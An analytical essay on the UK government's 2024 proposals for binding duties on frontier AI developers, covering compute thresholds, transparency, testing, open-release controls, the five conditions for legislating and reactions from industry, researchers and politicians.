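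Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, go further, arguing that returns to extra compute diminish so much that models built on small budgets will eventually approach the best. Thompson also worked on the study that found compute so important at the frontier. The two claims are compatible because that study describes the past few years, while the 2025 paper makes a forecast. If the forecast is right, any compute threshold will eventually stop separating dangerous models from the rest.

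Capability benchmarking, which was supposed to make up for these weaknesses, has its own. Ho and colleagues point out that most benchmarks become too easy within years or even months, and a test that all leading models pass, or all fail, cannot distinguish between them. They also found that companies' models have different strengths. Anthropic's, for example, did better on a coding test than their overall capability would predict, and worse on a test involving images. A single overall score could therefore hide a dangerous skill in one area, so officials would need separate tests for each risk and would have to keep replacing them.

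*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) favours compute as the trigger for regulation because nobody can test for a danger they have not thought of. It proposes a more modest use for capability tests, which would help officials decide when to change the compute threshold. If small models began to pass tests that only the largest had passed before, officials would lower the threshold. Under Britain's definition, that could bring in developers who were far from the frontier, and the government would have had to choose between covering the most advanced models and covering the most dangerous ones.

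## What developers might have had to do

A developer that crossed one of these thresholds would have had new legal duties, but the UK government said very little about what they would be. In one sentence of examples, in paragraph 74 of the response paper, it said the duties "could include" transparency measures, for example about training data; obligations on risk management, accountability and corporate governance; or action against potential harms, such as those from misuse or unfair bias, before or after training. The examples leave out testing a model before release, which the government raised in the next paragraph while discussing open release. It mentioned permits and licences only much later, in its reply to the consultation answers on legal responsibility.

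The government sounded more certain about the purpose of the duties, which "would ensure" that developers followed the white paper's principles. It named safety, security, transparency, fairness and accountability but left out contestability and redress, perhaps because people who want to challenge an AI decision usually deal with the deployer. Mondaq's *UK government sets out approach to AI regulation* said it was clear that any duties would follow the principles. But on the next page, in a list of questions for later work (Box 5), the government asked whether it should link the duties to the principles at all.

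### The 2023 guide to safety practices

The government had already described much more specific measures in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, published on 27 October 2023, five days before the Bletchley summit. The guide covers nine practices that officials had collected from companies, academics and civil society. Six came from voluntary commitments that leading companies had made that July, and the government added responsible capability scaling, measures against misuse, and audits of training data.

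The government called the guide a "potential menu" for a very small number of companies. It warned that the guide was not mandatory policy and that some of the practices might prove infeasible or undesirable. In the response paper, it listed all nine practices under voluntary measures. The practices are therefore weak evidence of what it would have put into law, but they show how detailed a duty must be for a company to comply with it. The last column of the table matches each practice with the examples in paragraph 74, a comparison the government did not make.

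| Practice | What a developer would do | Closest example in paragraph 74 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible capability scaling | Decide in advance how much risk is too much, which safeguards each level of risk needs and when to pause | Risk management |
| Model evaluations and red teaming | Test for dangerous capabilities, and have people attack the model as an adversary would | None |
| Model reporting and information sharing | Tell the government about a model before and during training and at release, and tell the public less | Transparency |
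| Security controls | Stop outsiders and staff from stealing the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work | None, though security is one of the principles |
| Reporting structure for vulnerabilities | Give outsiders a way to report flaws | None |
| Identifiers of AI-generated material | Research watermarks and databases of AI output | Action against misuse |
| Research on risks | Study the risks of AI and share the results | None |
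| Preventing and monitoring misuse | Filter requests and answers, restrict suspicious users and prepare to withdraw a model | Action against misuse |
| Data input controls and audits | Check training data for dangerous, private or biased material | Transparency and action against bias |

Many companies later adopted some of these practices voluntarily. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of companies' published safety policies by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found provisions on accountability in 12 policies and on how often to evaluate models in nine. Modest duties would have made some of these commitments legally binding.

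### Transparency

The government gave only one example of what developers might have to disclose, their training data, and did not say who would receive the information. Musicians, publishers and other rights holders wanted to know whether developers had used their work. The Intellectual Property Office had convened them and AI developers to agree a voluntary code on copyright, but the government announced in the response paper that the talks had failed. It promised to explore ways for rights holders to see whether a model had been trained on their content. Officials concerned with safety would want to know whether the data contained private information, misrepresented some group of people or included instructions for making weapons.

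In the 2023 guide, the UK government suggested that developers audit their data for such material before training. Software would do most of the searching, and specialists, such as biosecurity experts, would advise on what to look for. Regulators could see the sensitive results, while the public would get high-level information, such as the sources of the data. The government considered detailed information about training data commercially sensitive. A duty designed for safety might therefore do very little to protect copyright, because a novelist could not tell from a high-level summary whether a developer had copied her books.

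Data would also tell officials only part of what they needed to know about safety. The government acknowledged that a model can sometimes work out information that its developer has removed from the training data. Its guide suggested that developers tell the authorities much more before training begins:

- how much compute they plan to use, where it is and who provides it;
- what they have learned from training smaller models;
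- which dangerous capabilities they expect, and how they will test for them;
- why they think the risk of the training run is acceptable.

Developers would update this information during training, report the test results at release, and tell the authorities about security breaches, accidents and near misses. A "transparency measure" could mean all of this or a one-page summary of data sources. Transparency was probably still the duty most likely to become law. Respondents to the consultation strongly supported it, and the government included it every time it gave examples of possible duties.

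### Risk management and corporate governance

The government gave no example of a risk management duty, but the 2023 guide shows how one might work. The developer first decides which outcomes it would not accept, such as a model that significantly increases the risk of cyber-attacks. It then sets thresholds by describing test results that would show a model had reached that point, precisely enough for different observers to agree on whether it had. For each threshold, it commits to safeguards, then assesses the risk that remains after applying them. It might go ahead only if it had made the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", one of the standards the government suggested. Because a model's abilities can improve unexpectedly during training, the developer also sets a lower warning threshold so that it can act early.

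The effect of such a duty depends heavily on who sets the thresholds. A company that set its own could choose thresholds that its next model was unlikely to reach. If officials set them, they would have to know which capabilities were dangerous, and the government thought its understanding was still too poor. In 2023 it had suggested that companies set the thresholds after consulting governments and others, and perhaps publish them. It did not say in the response paper whether the law would work the same way.

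For corporate governance, the guide's suggestions included board approval of the safety policy, a named person responsible for each key decision, and separate roles within risk management. The UK government said in February 2024 that such arrangements might matter because companies were competing intensely to release more capable systems, and their commercial incentives might not always match the public good. But it had not decided on these duties either. In Box 5 it asked whether developers should face specific corporate governance requirements, and whether the law should make them consider and mitigate risks "to society or humanity at large". A board could easily show that it had considered such a risk by recording a discussion in its minutes, but a regulator would find it much harder to judge whether the company had done enough about it.

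### Action against misuse and bias

A duty to act against harm would go further, because a company can have an excellent risk policy and still release a harmful model. Before training, a developer could remove dangerous material from the dataset or add data about people who are underrepresented in it. After training, it could teach the model to refuse harmful requests, filter inputs and outputs, check users' identities and ban those who repeatedly try to bypass the filters. If these measures failed, it could withdraw the model or return to an earlier version. The UK government had suggested that companies rehearse these steps.

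The government did not say how well these measures would have to work. If every misuse of a model put its developer in breach of the law, hardly any developer could safely offer one. A duty to take reasonable steps would be more workable, but someone would have to decide what was reasonable and revise that standard as people found new ways around the safeguards. Stricter filters block more legitimate requests, and monitoring users reduces their privacy. In 2023 the government had recommended that developers measure these drawbacks, including how often their filters stop something harmless.

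### Testing before release

The government wrote cautiously about pre-deployment testing. It saw "an emerging consensus on the need to explore" capability testing and risk assessment for the most powerful systems, including those that developers might release openly. In its reply to respondents it went further, saying that all powerful and potentially dangerous systems "should be thoroughly risk-assessed" before release. It did not say that the law should require this, or that anyone other than the developer should do it. Where it described testing as part of its proposals, it meant tests by the AI Safety Institute, which relied on companies' cooperation.

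The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee had asked for much more. On 2 February 2024, four days before the government published its response, it called for mandatory safety tests for high-risk, high-impact models and said it would be "naïve" to rely on voluntary commitments from a few firms. The committee was not especially alarmed about AI. Lewis Silkin's *UK regulation of AI and large language models* (2024) quotes its complaint that the government had moved too far towards "a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety". In her reply that April, Donelan (2024) agreed that some binding measures would ultimately be necessary and gave transparency and accountability as examples, but she did not take up the call for mandatory tests. The government therefore probably left testing out of paragraph 74 deliberately.

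A legal duty to test would need to specify many details, such as when to test and what to test for. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) that companies usually run several structured tests in a given field and then analyse the results. The 2023 guide suggests testing an earlier model before training starts, the new model at set points during training, and the finished model extensively before release and at intervals afterwards. Testers would look for skill at cyber-attacks, deception, and helping users to make biological or chemical weapons, and would check whether the model could copy itself to other computers and run there.

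In the guide, the government also wanted outsiders to test models, especially before release. These testers would need enough time, access to a version of the model without its safeguards, and the ability to train it further. They should also be free, within limits, to discuss what they found. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* argues that outsiders can check a company's safety claims without a conflict of interest. If a law merely required developers to "test" their models, a company could comply by running a few easy tests itself, without involving outsiders. A law with a fixed pass mark would have been premature in 2024, since the government acknowledged that many important properties of models had no accepted test.

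### How test results could restrict open release

The UK government said that openness had been beneficial overall for innovation, transparency and accountability, and that open access could help reduce some of the risks from powerful models. But it also thought open release could make misuse more likely. It suggested that test results could "inform the deployment options available for a model" and change the precautions a developer had to take before release.

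The UK government's 2023 guide shows what a developer's release options might be. A developer can use a model internally, offer it to a few customers, offer it to the public through an online service, give it tools such as internet access, or publish the weights. The government called publishing the weights "irreversible deployment", because the developer cannot recall a model that other people have downloaded. It recommended small or reversible releases first, so that developers could notice harm while they could still act.

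The same test result could therefore justify one kind of release and rule out another. Suppose a model can help an amateur to make a dangerous pathogen, but its safeguards reliably block such requests. The developer might reasonably offer the model online, where it can keep the safeguards in place, watch for attempts to evade them and withdraw the model if they fail. If it published the weights, users could remove the safeguards and train the model to do more. Before an open release, testers would therefore learn most from testing a version without safeguards, preferably after training it further themselves.

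This is a good argument for treating open release differently, but it applies only to models with dangerous capabilities. A blanket restriction would deprive researchers of models they use to study safety and help companies that sell access to closed ones. A few consultation respondents worried about wider access to models, including leaks and malicious use, and a similar number stressed the value of open source. In Box 5, the government asked whether certain capabilities should trigger controls on open release, what the controls might be, how to set the thresholds and what harm the controls might do. Donelan told the Lords committee only that any future measures would aim to avoid or minimise damage to valuable open-source work. British controls would achieve little if people in Britain could download an equally dangerous model published by a foreign company.

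### Permits, licences and pauses

In paragraph 168, the UK government said it was "exploring" obligations that respondents had suggested. These included licences for models, permits to put them on the market, rules on governance and accountability, greater transparency and amendments to current law. Licences and permits are best described as options the government had not ruled out, since only a few respondents had asked for them and the government did not mention them in section 5.2, where it made its case for binding rules.

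The proposal did not define licences or pre-market permits. A pre-market permit would presumably require a developer to get official approval for each model before putting it on the market, whereas most of the other duties would let a company release a model unless someone stopped it. A licence might also require approval for each model, or it might allow a company to develop powerful models as long as it met certain conditions.

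An official could grant a permit certifying that the developer had done the required tests and reduced the risks they revealed as far as was reasonably practicable. The permit could not honestly certify that the system was safe, since even the AI Safety Institute would not declare any system safe. It would still be useful, but the public might well take it as a guarantee of safety.

Respondents overall were less interested in such strong measures. When the government asked for more effective ways to govern foundation models than measuring compute, about a third supported measures such as technical standards and assurance (checking that a system is trustworthy). Respondents thought audits and evaluations would work, and some wanted to make them mandatory. Some wanted monitoring after release, and one proposed a "sandbox", a controlled setting for trying out a model before deployment. Only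 a small number asked for statutory requirements on foundation models, and a few supported moratoriums, bans or limits. The government nonetheless said it was looking at targeted interventions because of "repeated calls" for them. It may have been thinking of the many respondents who said, in answer to another question, that foundation models might need their own regulatory approach.

The government also left open whether it might stop a company from developing a model. It hoped to build a consensus on whether any conditions would justify pausing "specific systems", and Box 5 asked at what stage a pause could be necessary. The 2023 guide left pausing to the company, which would prepare to halt training or reduce access if a model reached a risk threshold before the agreed safeguards were ready. Such a pause would be much narrower than the six-month pause on training that the Future of Life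 Institute had called for, since it would affect one model and end when the safeguards were in place.

### One model under a light and a strict law

Fernhill, a fictional British company, is about to train Wren, a model well above the threshold, and plans to publish its weights. What the government wrote is compatible with either a light law or a strict one. A light law might contain only the examples in paragraph 74, in their mildest form. A strict law might add mandatory testing, permits and controls on open release, and take its details from the 2023 guide.

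Before training, the light law requires Fernhill to publish a short description of its data and have its board approve a risk policy, which Fernhill writes itself. The strict law also requires it to send a public body its compute plans, its predictions of Wren's capabilities and its reasons for thinking the training run safe enough. The government did not say which body this would be, or whether it could refuse permission for the run. The AI Safety Institute had the expertise but was not a regulator.

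Halfway through training, Wren proves unexpectedly good at breaking into computer systems. Under the light law, Fernhill follows its own policy, which may allow training to continue. The strict law requires Fernhill to pause until its security is good enough to stop criminals from stealing Wren's weights. Nobody knows who would order the pause, what evidence they would need or how Fernhill could get it lifted.

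After training, Fernhill's staff find that Wren refuses to help with cyber-attacks. This is enough for the light law, if that law requires tests at all. Under the strict law, outside testers also examine a version without safeguards and discover that it can attack the kind of software hospitals use. The government had not decided whether such testers should come from the AI Safety Institute, a regulator or a private firm, or who would see their results. The testers could help hospitals by warning them, but would also help attackers if they published too much detail. In 2023 the government had suggested giving officials the full findings and publishing a version without the dangerous parts.

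Fernhill must then decide how to release Wren. Under the light law, it can note the risk, conclude that the benefits to researchers outweigh it, and publish the weights. Under the strict law, it can offer Wren only as an online service, with filters and identity checks, until it shows that open release would be acceptably safe. Someone would need the power to refuse open release, and Fernhill would presumably want a right of appeal. The UK government asked only what new regulatory powers, "if any", the law would need.

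If Fernhill published Wren's weights anyway, it would break the strict law, but the government proposed no penalty. In Box 5, the government asked what enforcement should look like and whether civil or criminal liability needed updating. Donelan said in April that legal experts were reviewing liability for harm from these models. A fine might deter other companies, but people who had already downloaded Wren would still have it.

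## The conditions set before any law

Neither a light law nor a strict one could follow until the UK government had satisfied itself on several points, which it set out in paragraph 76 of the response paper. It started from a general premise, that every country would have to legislate on AI "once understanding of risk has matured". If it acted too soon, binding measures might fail to deal with the risks, go out of date quickly or stifle innovation, and the government thought this could happen even with highly targeted ones. It then gave five conditions:

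1. Existing mitigations are no longer adequate.
2. The government has identified interventions that would reduce the risks in a targeted way.
3. The government is not sufficiently confident that all relevant parties would carry out voluntary measures effectively.
4. The government has concluded that existing legal powers could not deal with the risks effectively.
5. The government is confident that mandatory measures would significantly reduce risk without unduly dampening innovation and competition.

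The government set out its conditions in three differently worded sentences. It "would consider" binding measures if existing mitigations were inadequate and it had found targeted interventions. It "would only consider" legislation if it doubted the voluntary measures and if existing powers fell short. It would also need to be confident about the effects of the law "prior to legislating".

### How the conditions fit together

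On a natural reading, all five conditions must hold at once. The words "only" and "prior to" make the last three necessary. The first two are worded more loosely, since saying that the government "would consider" acting in some circumstances does not rule out acting in others. But the government would have little reason to legislate if existing mitigations were adequate, and nothing to put in a bill if it had not identified any interventions.

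Meeting every condition would still not have committed the government to a law. It promised only to consider one, and the executive summary said it would legislate "when we are confident that it is the right thing to do". The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), published that May, presented the commitment as firmer than it was. It said that the government "would bring forward legislation" if it became necessary, and quoted the first four conditions but not the fifth.

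The conditions overlap, because voluntary measures and existing law are the main "existing mitigations". They also leave a gap. If every company kept its promises but the promises were too weak to prevent serious harm, existing mitigations would be inadequate, yet the government would have no reason to doubt that companies would carry out the voluntary measures. Read strictly, paragraph 76 would then rule out a law even though voluntary measures had clearly failed. The government can hardly have meant this. Earlier in the section, it said that countries would want binding measures if voluntary ones were "incommensurate to the risk", which would cover promises that are too weak even if companies keep them. It could have avoided the problem by using that wording again.

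The condition on voluntary measures is also much easier to meet than the one on the law's effects. The government meets the first if it lacks confidence about just one relevant company, even without proof that anyone has broken a promise. To meet the other, it must be confident in a remedy that nobody has tried. A government with little evidence will therefore doubt both the companies and its own law, and under paragraph 76 it will not legislate. Better evidence could change that.

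### No measure, date or judge

The government set no numerical threshold for any of the conditions. It did not say how much risk would make existing mitigations inadequate, how many companies would have to fall short, or how much lost innovation would be undue. It set no date for reviewing the conditions and named nobody to decide whether they were met; the subject of each condition is "we". The AI Safety Institute would supply evidence, but the government gave it no power to declare a condition met and gave Parliament no part in the decision.

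The vaguest condition is that understanding must have matured. The government did not say whether this meant reaching some fixed level or catching up with the newest models. Understanding might never catch up, because it could improve every year and still fall further behind the technology. The government believed that something like this was already happening, and wrote that developers were building systems that "outpace the ability of government and regulators to make them safe".

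If ministers also wait until they find existing mitigations inadequate before starting work on a bill, companies might release two more sets of models before the law takes effect. In the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), taken on 13 December, Donelan told MPs that the next set of models would come out within six months, and that legislating in Britain took about a year on average. She reasonably used this to argue for testing models straight away instead of waiting for a bill.

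Loose conditions have some merit, because a numerical trigger for legislation could go out of date as fast as a fixed compute threshold, and companies could try to stay just below it. The government introduced the conditions on voluntary measures and existing powers with the words "as with any decision to legislate", so it evidently regarded them as the ordinary questions a minister asks before proposing any new rules. If so, developers and the public could learn very little from them about AI in particular.

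The Commons committee wanted firmer conditions. It asked the government to consider further which criteria would trigger a decision to legislate, including which indicators of model performance and which training requirements, such as compute, it would use. It also recommended that the next government give Parliament a quarterly review, summarising technical developments relevant to the criteria and assessing whether they had been met. Ministers would still have made that judgement, but against stated criteria and on a fixed schedule. The Labour government replied in January 2025, accepting that AI-specific legislation was required and promising a consultation, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025).

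### What the government had already conceded

The UK government published its conditions alongside its case for new duties, and in making that case it went some way towards meeting them.

The government came closest to finding a condition met when it assessed existing legal powers. In its reply to respondents, it said "our analysis shows" that regulators have difficulty reaching developers, and it thought existing law was "currently unlikely" to affect those developers in a way that reduced the risk enough. That is very nearly the finding that paragraph 76 called for, but the government held back out of caution and still called its analysis initial.

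Two months earlier, Sarah Munby, the permanent secretary at DSIT, had told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that regulators typically already had the basic legal powers they needed. She gave the example of data protection law, which already required organisations to be fair and not to discriminate. She thought the ICO could explain how to comply with those duties when using AI through guidance, without new powers. She said her department would have acted on any clear gaps, but most of its conversations with regulators were not revealing any. Munby was talking about regulators in general and not about the few companies building the most powerful models, so her evidence can be reconciled with the government's later view that there was a gap. Even so, it suggests that the government's confidence in that view was rather new.

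The government was inconsistent about whether existing mitigations were adequate. It called its overall approach "right today" but also said that this approach might leave the developers of the most capable systems unaccountable. The phrase "no longer adequate" implies that the mitigations had been adequate until then, which is hard to reconcile with a complaint that existing law had never properly covered these developers. The government was also tentative about voluntary measures. It wrote that countries would want binding rules if capabilities kept growing exponentially and if voluntary measures fell short, and said only that it thought the second condition "could be the case". Computer Weekly made this sound more certain by reporting that the government had noted such measures would "likely" be incommensurate to the risk.

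Because the companies were competing with each other, the government also had doubts about whether they would keep their promises, and it said it would have to be "highly vigilant" about whether they meaningfully complied. Voluntary arrangements would become much harder to run if more companies began building such systems. But the leading companies had published their safety policies when asked, and the AI Safety Institute had begun testing models. One official was franker in private, telling the Financial Times in January 2024 that the government was "reliant on goodwill on both sides". The official said this goodwill had held so far but "could always break down" and depended heavily on the character of individual chief executives. Someone who believed that could hardly be confident in "all relevant parties". The government could reasonably have declared this condition met in February 2024,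 but it chose not to.

The government was much further from meeting the other two conditions. It knew whom it wanted to regulate but had not decided what they should have to do, and in Box 5 it was still asking which specific risks a law should address. It could not be confident about the effect on innovation and competition until it knew what the duties were. It also asked there how to avoid creating barriers to companies entering the market and growing, and section 5.2 contains no estimate of any duty's cost.

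The government said it did not have a mature understanding. It described its "first challenge" as "one of knowledge", because it did not fully understand what the most powerful systems could do.

The government was therefore close to accepting that the existing arrangements were not good enough. It still lacked an understanding of the risks, a set of duties and an idea of their cost. Acquiring these was largely its own job, so ministers could postpone a law indefinitely by leaving the work unfinished. Companies could do little to hasten or delay a law, except by behaving badly enough to destroy any remaining confidence in them.

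### The tests reported in January 2024

Ministers had been giving shorter versions of the conditions for some months. On 14 November 2023, Lord Bassam, a Labour peer, asked whether Britain would copy President Biden's executive order. According to Hansard (2023), the official record of parliamentary debates, Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, replied that the government might still legislate if two conditions were met, namely that evidence of substantial risks emerged and that measures without legal force would not work against them. Camrose added that the government opposed only legislation written before anyone fully understood the technology, and he quoted the computer scientist Yann LeCun's comparison of regulating AI now to regulating commercial air travel in 1925.

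Three weeks later another Labour peer, Lord Browne of Ladyton, asked what timescale the government thought appropriate. Camrose gave none, but said the response to the white paper consultation would include an update. Browne called the policy "masterly inactivity", a description he considered generous (Hansard, 2023). Donelan told the Commons committee on 13 December that every country would eventually have to legislate, but that the timing "has not been set". She ruled out a bill in that session of Parliament. Greg Clark, the committee's Conservative chair, asked how a one-clause bill could stifle innovation if it only required regulators to have due regard to the government's own principles. Donelan answered that it would be "very peculiar" to legislate on that aspect of AI alone.

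In January 2024 the Financial Times reported that ministers were about to publish "key tests" for legislation. It did not name its sources, and two of the four tests in the table came from a single person.

| Test reported in January | What the government published in February |
|---|---|
| The AI Safety Institute's systems fail to identify risks | No such condition; the nearest is that existing mitigations are no longer adequate |
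| Companies fail to keep their voluntary commitments | A lack of confidence that all relevant parties would carry out voluntary measures effectively |
| Companies resist updates to those commitments, such as requests for access to code or new testing requirements | No separate condition, though resistance might reduce confidence in voluntary measures |
| Evidence shows that a law would reduce risks without stifling innovation | Confidence that mandatory measures would significantly reduce risk without unduly dampening innovation and competition |
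| Not reported | The government has identified targeted interventions |
| Not reported | Existing legal powers could not deal with the risks effectively |

The first three reported tests describe events that an outsider could often verify, such as a company breaking a promise or refusing to show its code. According to the newspaper, any one of these events could prompt legislation if the evidence supported a law. The government's published conditions are instead judgements that only it could make, and all of them had to be met. They are easier to meet in one respect, because ministers could lose confidence in a company before it broke any promise, but overall they gave ministers far more room to decide against legislating yet. It is not certain that the government weakened the draft, because the newspaper's sources may have made it sound more definite than it was.

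The reported test on the AI Safety Institute does not appear in the published proposal. Tech Monitor, a trade publication, understood it to cover risks that the institute missed in a new application and that then spread after release. Such a failure would have been a reason to legislate under that test, but under the published premise about maturity it would suggest that understanding was still immature, and so would be a reason to wait.

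DSIT would not confirm any of this. It told both Tech Monitor and UKTN, the technology news site that published *UK to publish tests to determine AI legislation*, that it would not speculate about the contents of its response. In a House of Lords written question (HL1613), a member asked how the government was deciding the criteria for the tests and how it planned to conduct them. The answer, reproduced on the website Parallel Parliament, named no criteria. The government said that it was "willing to legislate if required" but had to understand the issues first, that it had set up the AI Safety Institute for this reason, and that further details would follow "very shortly" in its response to the consultation. Paragraph 76 of that response gave the criteria, but the government never explained how it would apply them.

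### The promised timetable

Although it set no date for a law, the UK government did set some for the work that would have to come first. It promised to:

- discuss possible interventions for highly capable AI, including the question of open release, with a range of experts in the summer of 2024;
- publish an update on new responsibilities for developers by the end of 2024;
- publish an update to its 2023 guide to safety practices, also by the end of 2024.

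The government also said it would publish what it learned from the experts in a series of discussion papers, but gave no date. The review of gaps in regulators' powers and the AI Safety Institute's contribution to policy were both to continue "on an ongoing basis". The first edition of an international scientific report on AI safety, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, was due in the spring.

This work was reasonably well suited to the conditions the government had not met. Experts could help it choose targeted duties and judge their cost, while the institute and Bengio's report could improve its understanding of the risks. But the government did not commit to saying, at the end of the year or at any other time, whether the conditions had been met, so it could have kept all these promises by publishing more questions.

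Camrose repeated the commitments on 22 March 2024, during a debate on a private member's bill from the Conservative peer Lord Holmes that would have created an AI authority. He told the Lords that the government planned to publish the experts' findings and an update on its thinking "later this year", according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2024). He also said that the bill's requirement for companies to have a designated AI officer would be premature, even for developers of the most capable systems, until the government knew more about the risks and about which mitigations worked. A few respondents to the consultation had suggested a similar role. This was a fairly mild duty, so the government presumably did not yet know enough to impose licences or mandatory tests either.

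The government's language did not change that spring. When asked on 1 May what it was doing to draft legislation, it replied that it would not rush to regulate until there was "a mature understanding of risk", as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Nine days later Lord Empey, an Ulster Unionist peer, complained in the Lords that Britain was losing the momentum Sunak had created. Camrose disagreed and saw "a real advantage to waiting for the right moment". Sunak's government lost office that July, leaving the update it had promised on developers' duties to Labour ministers.

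## How companies, researchers, unions and politicians received it

Sifted's *AI startups stay cool as UK signals ‘binding’ safety requirements* (2024) and Computer Weekly's *Government reaffirms commitment to hold off on AI laws* (2024) reported on the same response paper. Both headlines are accurate, because the government argued for binding rules on the developers of the most powerful AI but declined to introduce any. Between February and May 2024, people debated whether the delay was sensible and whether these developers were the right ones to worry about.

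Sifted reported that startups building products with AI seemed reassured that the government's approach would be good for business. They had little reason to worry anyway, because the duties were meant for a handful of much larger companies.

### The praise in the press release

Much of the published praise came from the UK government's own press release, *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership*, which included eight quotations from outside the department. The government chose them, so they are almost no guide to how opinion was divided, but they do show what supporters favoured in the paper.

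| Organisation | What its representative welcomed | Any mention of new rules for developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | The response in general; called for "responsible and flexible regulation" | No |
| Cohere, an AI developer | An "agile" approach based on principles and context | No |
| Google DeepMind | The balance between innovation and safety, and more money for regulators | No |
| Amazon | Efforts to set up guardrails while allowing innovation | No |
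| techUK, the technology trade association | A "pro-innovation and pro-safety approach", which it wanted delivered quickly | No, though it wanted gaps in regulation identified |
| Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a group of four regulators | Nothing specific; described its members' work on the principles | No |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a think tank | The "firm recognition" that new legislation would be needed | Yes |
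| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation | Support for regulators, and the admission of a gap around the most compute-intensive systems | Yes, indirectly |

The new duties would almost certainly have applied to Google DeepMind and might have applied to the other three companies, but none of the four mentioned them. The companies evidently liked the context-based approach, but their quotations don't show whether they would have accepted or opposed binding rules on themselves.

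Donelan used the quotations that afternoon, telling the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that many of them described a pro-innovation approach "remarkably different" from the EU's, according to the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2024). She presented this as the view of people in the sector, not just the government.

### The case for waiting

The Confederation of British Industry (CBI), a large employers' organisation, was more direct than the technology companies. Computer Weekly quoted Benjamin Reid, its director of technology and innovation, who said the government should be applauded for "avoiding the temptation to rush to legislate". He thought a principles-based approach would leave companies room to innovate.

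The UK government had warned that a law passed too early might fail to address the risks, go out of date or stifle innovation. The first was a serious worry in February 2024, when the AI Safety Institute had only just begun testing models. A law written then might have made companies test for the wrong risks and falsely reassured the public.

Donelan talked more about the danger of a law going out of date. She told the peers that large language models could barely produce a coherent sentence four years earlier and could now pass bar and medical exams. She did not want to "bind our hands with something that is out of date" by the time it became law. Her best example came in a discussion of investment in computing, though she did not connect it with legislation. She said that compute was essential for now, but that algorithms might become more important and developers might learn to spread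 training across several sources of compute. Either change could open the industry to more people, including bad actors. A law that identified developers by their compute would then miss some of them.

She thought one of the biggest risks of AI was that people would become too scared to use it, and that businesses and public services would adopt it slowly. Dealing with the risks would therefore help to secure the benefits, and she called safety and innovation "two sides of the same coin". But if people adopt AI because they trust it, a well-made law might speed up adoption. In its Count Your Pennies example, the government had itself worried that firms might avoid AI because nobody further up the supply chain was liable for its faults.

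A stronger argument for delay is that a government can pass a law later with better evidence but will find it hard to undo a bad one. Manancourt, Bristow and Clarke, political journalists who were otherwise unimpressed, made a version of this argument in *Rishi bides his time on AI*, a Politico newsletter, saying that waiting "might not be the worst approach". They wrote that the EU now had to put the first law of its kind into practice, and they doubted that it enforced its existing laws well, citing its data protection rules. Britain could watch what happened before writing its own law. In December, Donelan had also told MPs to look at the EU's AI Act and how industry had responded to it, in evidence published by UK Parliament. Greg Clark, the Conservative chair of the Commons science committee, also thought the EU was legislating before it knew what legislation it needed.

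This argument holds only if delay does little harm, and some of Donelan's other evidence suggests it might do more. Baroness Harding, a Conservative peer, asked how the AI Safety Institute was choosing between risks that needed action now and research that might matter in 50 years. Donelan rejected the distinction. She said some risks might be two years or two months away because new models were coming, and that it would be irresponsible to prepare only for those the government could already see. Her director-general for digital technologies, Emran Mian, said the department resisted the terms "near-term" and "long-term" for the same reason. That is a good reason to research every kind of risk at once, but it also makes it harder to defend postponing a law without setting a date to reconsider.

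### Supporters of a law who wanted it sooner

In the press release, Tommy Shaffer Shane of CLTR said that moving quickly while thinking carefully about the details would be crucial. In a longer reaction, *The UK is heading in the right direction on AI regulation*, he and his colleagues Whittlestone and Robinson welcomed the case for targeted rules and supported using existing regulators for most AI, but were concerned that the government was moving too slowly.

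They accepted that early rules might go out of date or hold back innovation, but argued that delay also had drawbacks. Existing harms would continue and new ones would appear, other countries would set the terms of regulation, and British businesses might invest less because they did not know what rules were coming. "There will never be a perfect time to act," they wrote, because information about AI would always be incomplete. They found the government's conditions for legislating "extremely broadly defined", which left the government with no clear target.

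Whittlestone and colleagues also separated the decision to start work on a law from the decision about its contents. They expected the process to take several years even if it began at once, and thought officials could settle many details while drafting. They thought most of the questions in Box 5, the government's list of unsolved problems, would never have complete answers, and wanted ministers to say which ones they had to answer first and what a "good enough" answer would look like, partly to show that Britain was "not just stalling". This answers the government better than a general call for urgency, because it gives ministers something to do before their understanding has matured.

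Their eight recommendations included:

- a timetable for the government's next proposals and for contributions from outside experts, with sharper conditions for legislating and set times for checking them;
- a clear statement of who within government owned the risks of AI, who oversaw that work and who audited it;
- an account of how officials would set and adapt the thresholds, and whether to include some narrow models in fields such as biotechnology;
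- an official view of best practice, at the latest by the summit then expected in France in January 2025, and a commitment to make it compulsory for frontier AI companies;
- an explanation of how the rules would avoid giving a few large technology companies even more power;
- immediate duties on frontier companies to report large training runs and give the AI Safety Institute access to their models.

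The duty to report and give access is especially hard to reject on the government's own grounds. Ministers said they could not legislate because they knew too little about the models, and this duty would have given them more information. It would not have required anyone to know in advance which safeguards worked. Whittlestone and colleagues suggested that the government might act without a full AI bill, through secondary legislation (rules that ministers make under an existing Act) or other existing law, but they did not name a British Act that would have allowed it. The United States had used an old defence law to make companies report.

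CLTR openly said that it had been involved in the policy. Whittlestone, its head of AI policy, had spent one day a week over the previous few months on secondment to DSIT, working with the teams on AI regulation. CLTR had been advising officials on laws for frontier models since late 2022, and on 24 January 2024 it helped DSIT bring together academics and campaigners to advise Donelan. Because CLTR had argued inside government for the change it was praising, its praise carries less weight than it otherwise would, and its complaint about the pace carries more.

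GovAI was warmer and asked for less. Markus Anderljung, its head of policy, said British policy was "evolving in a positive direction". He was particularly pleased that the government had acknowledged a gap in how companies develop and release the most compute-intensive systems. In the press release, he did not call for faster action.

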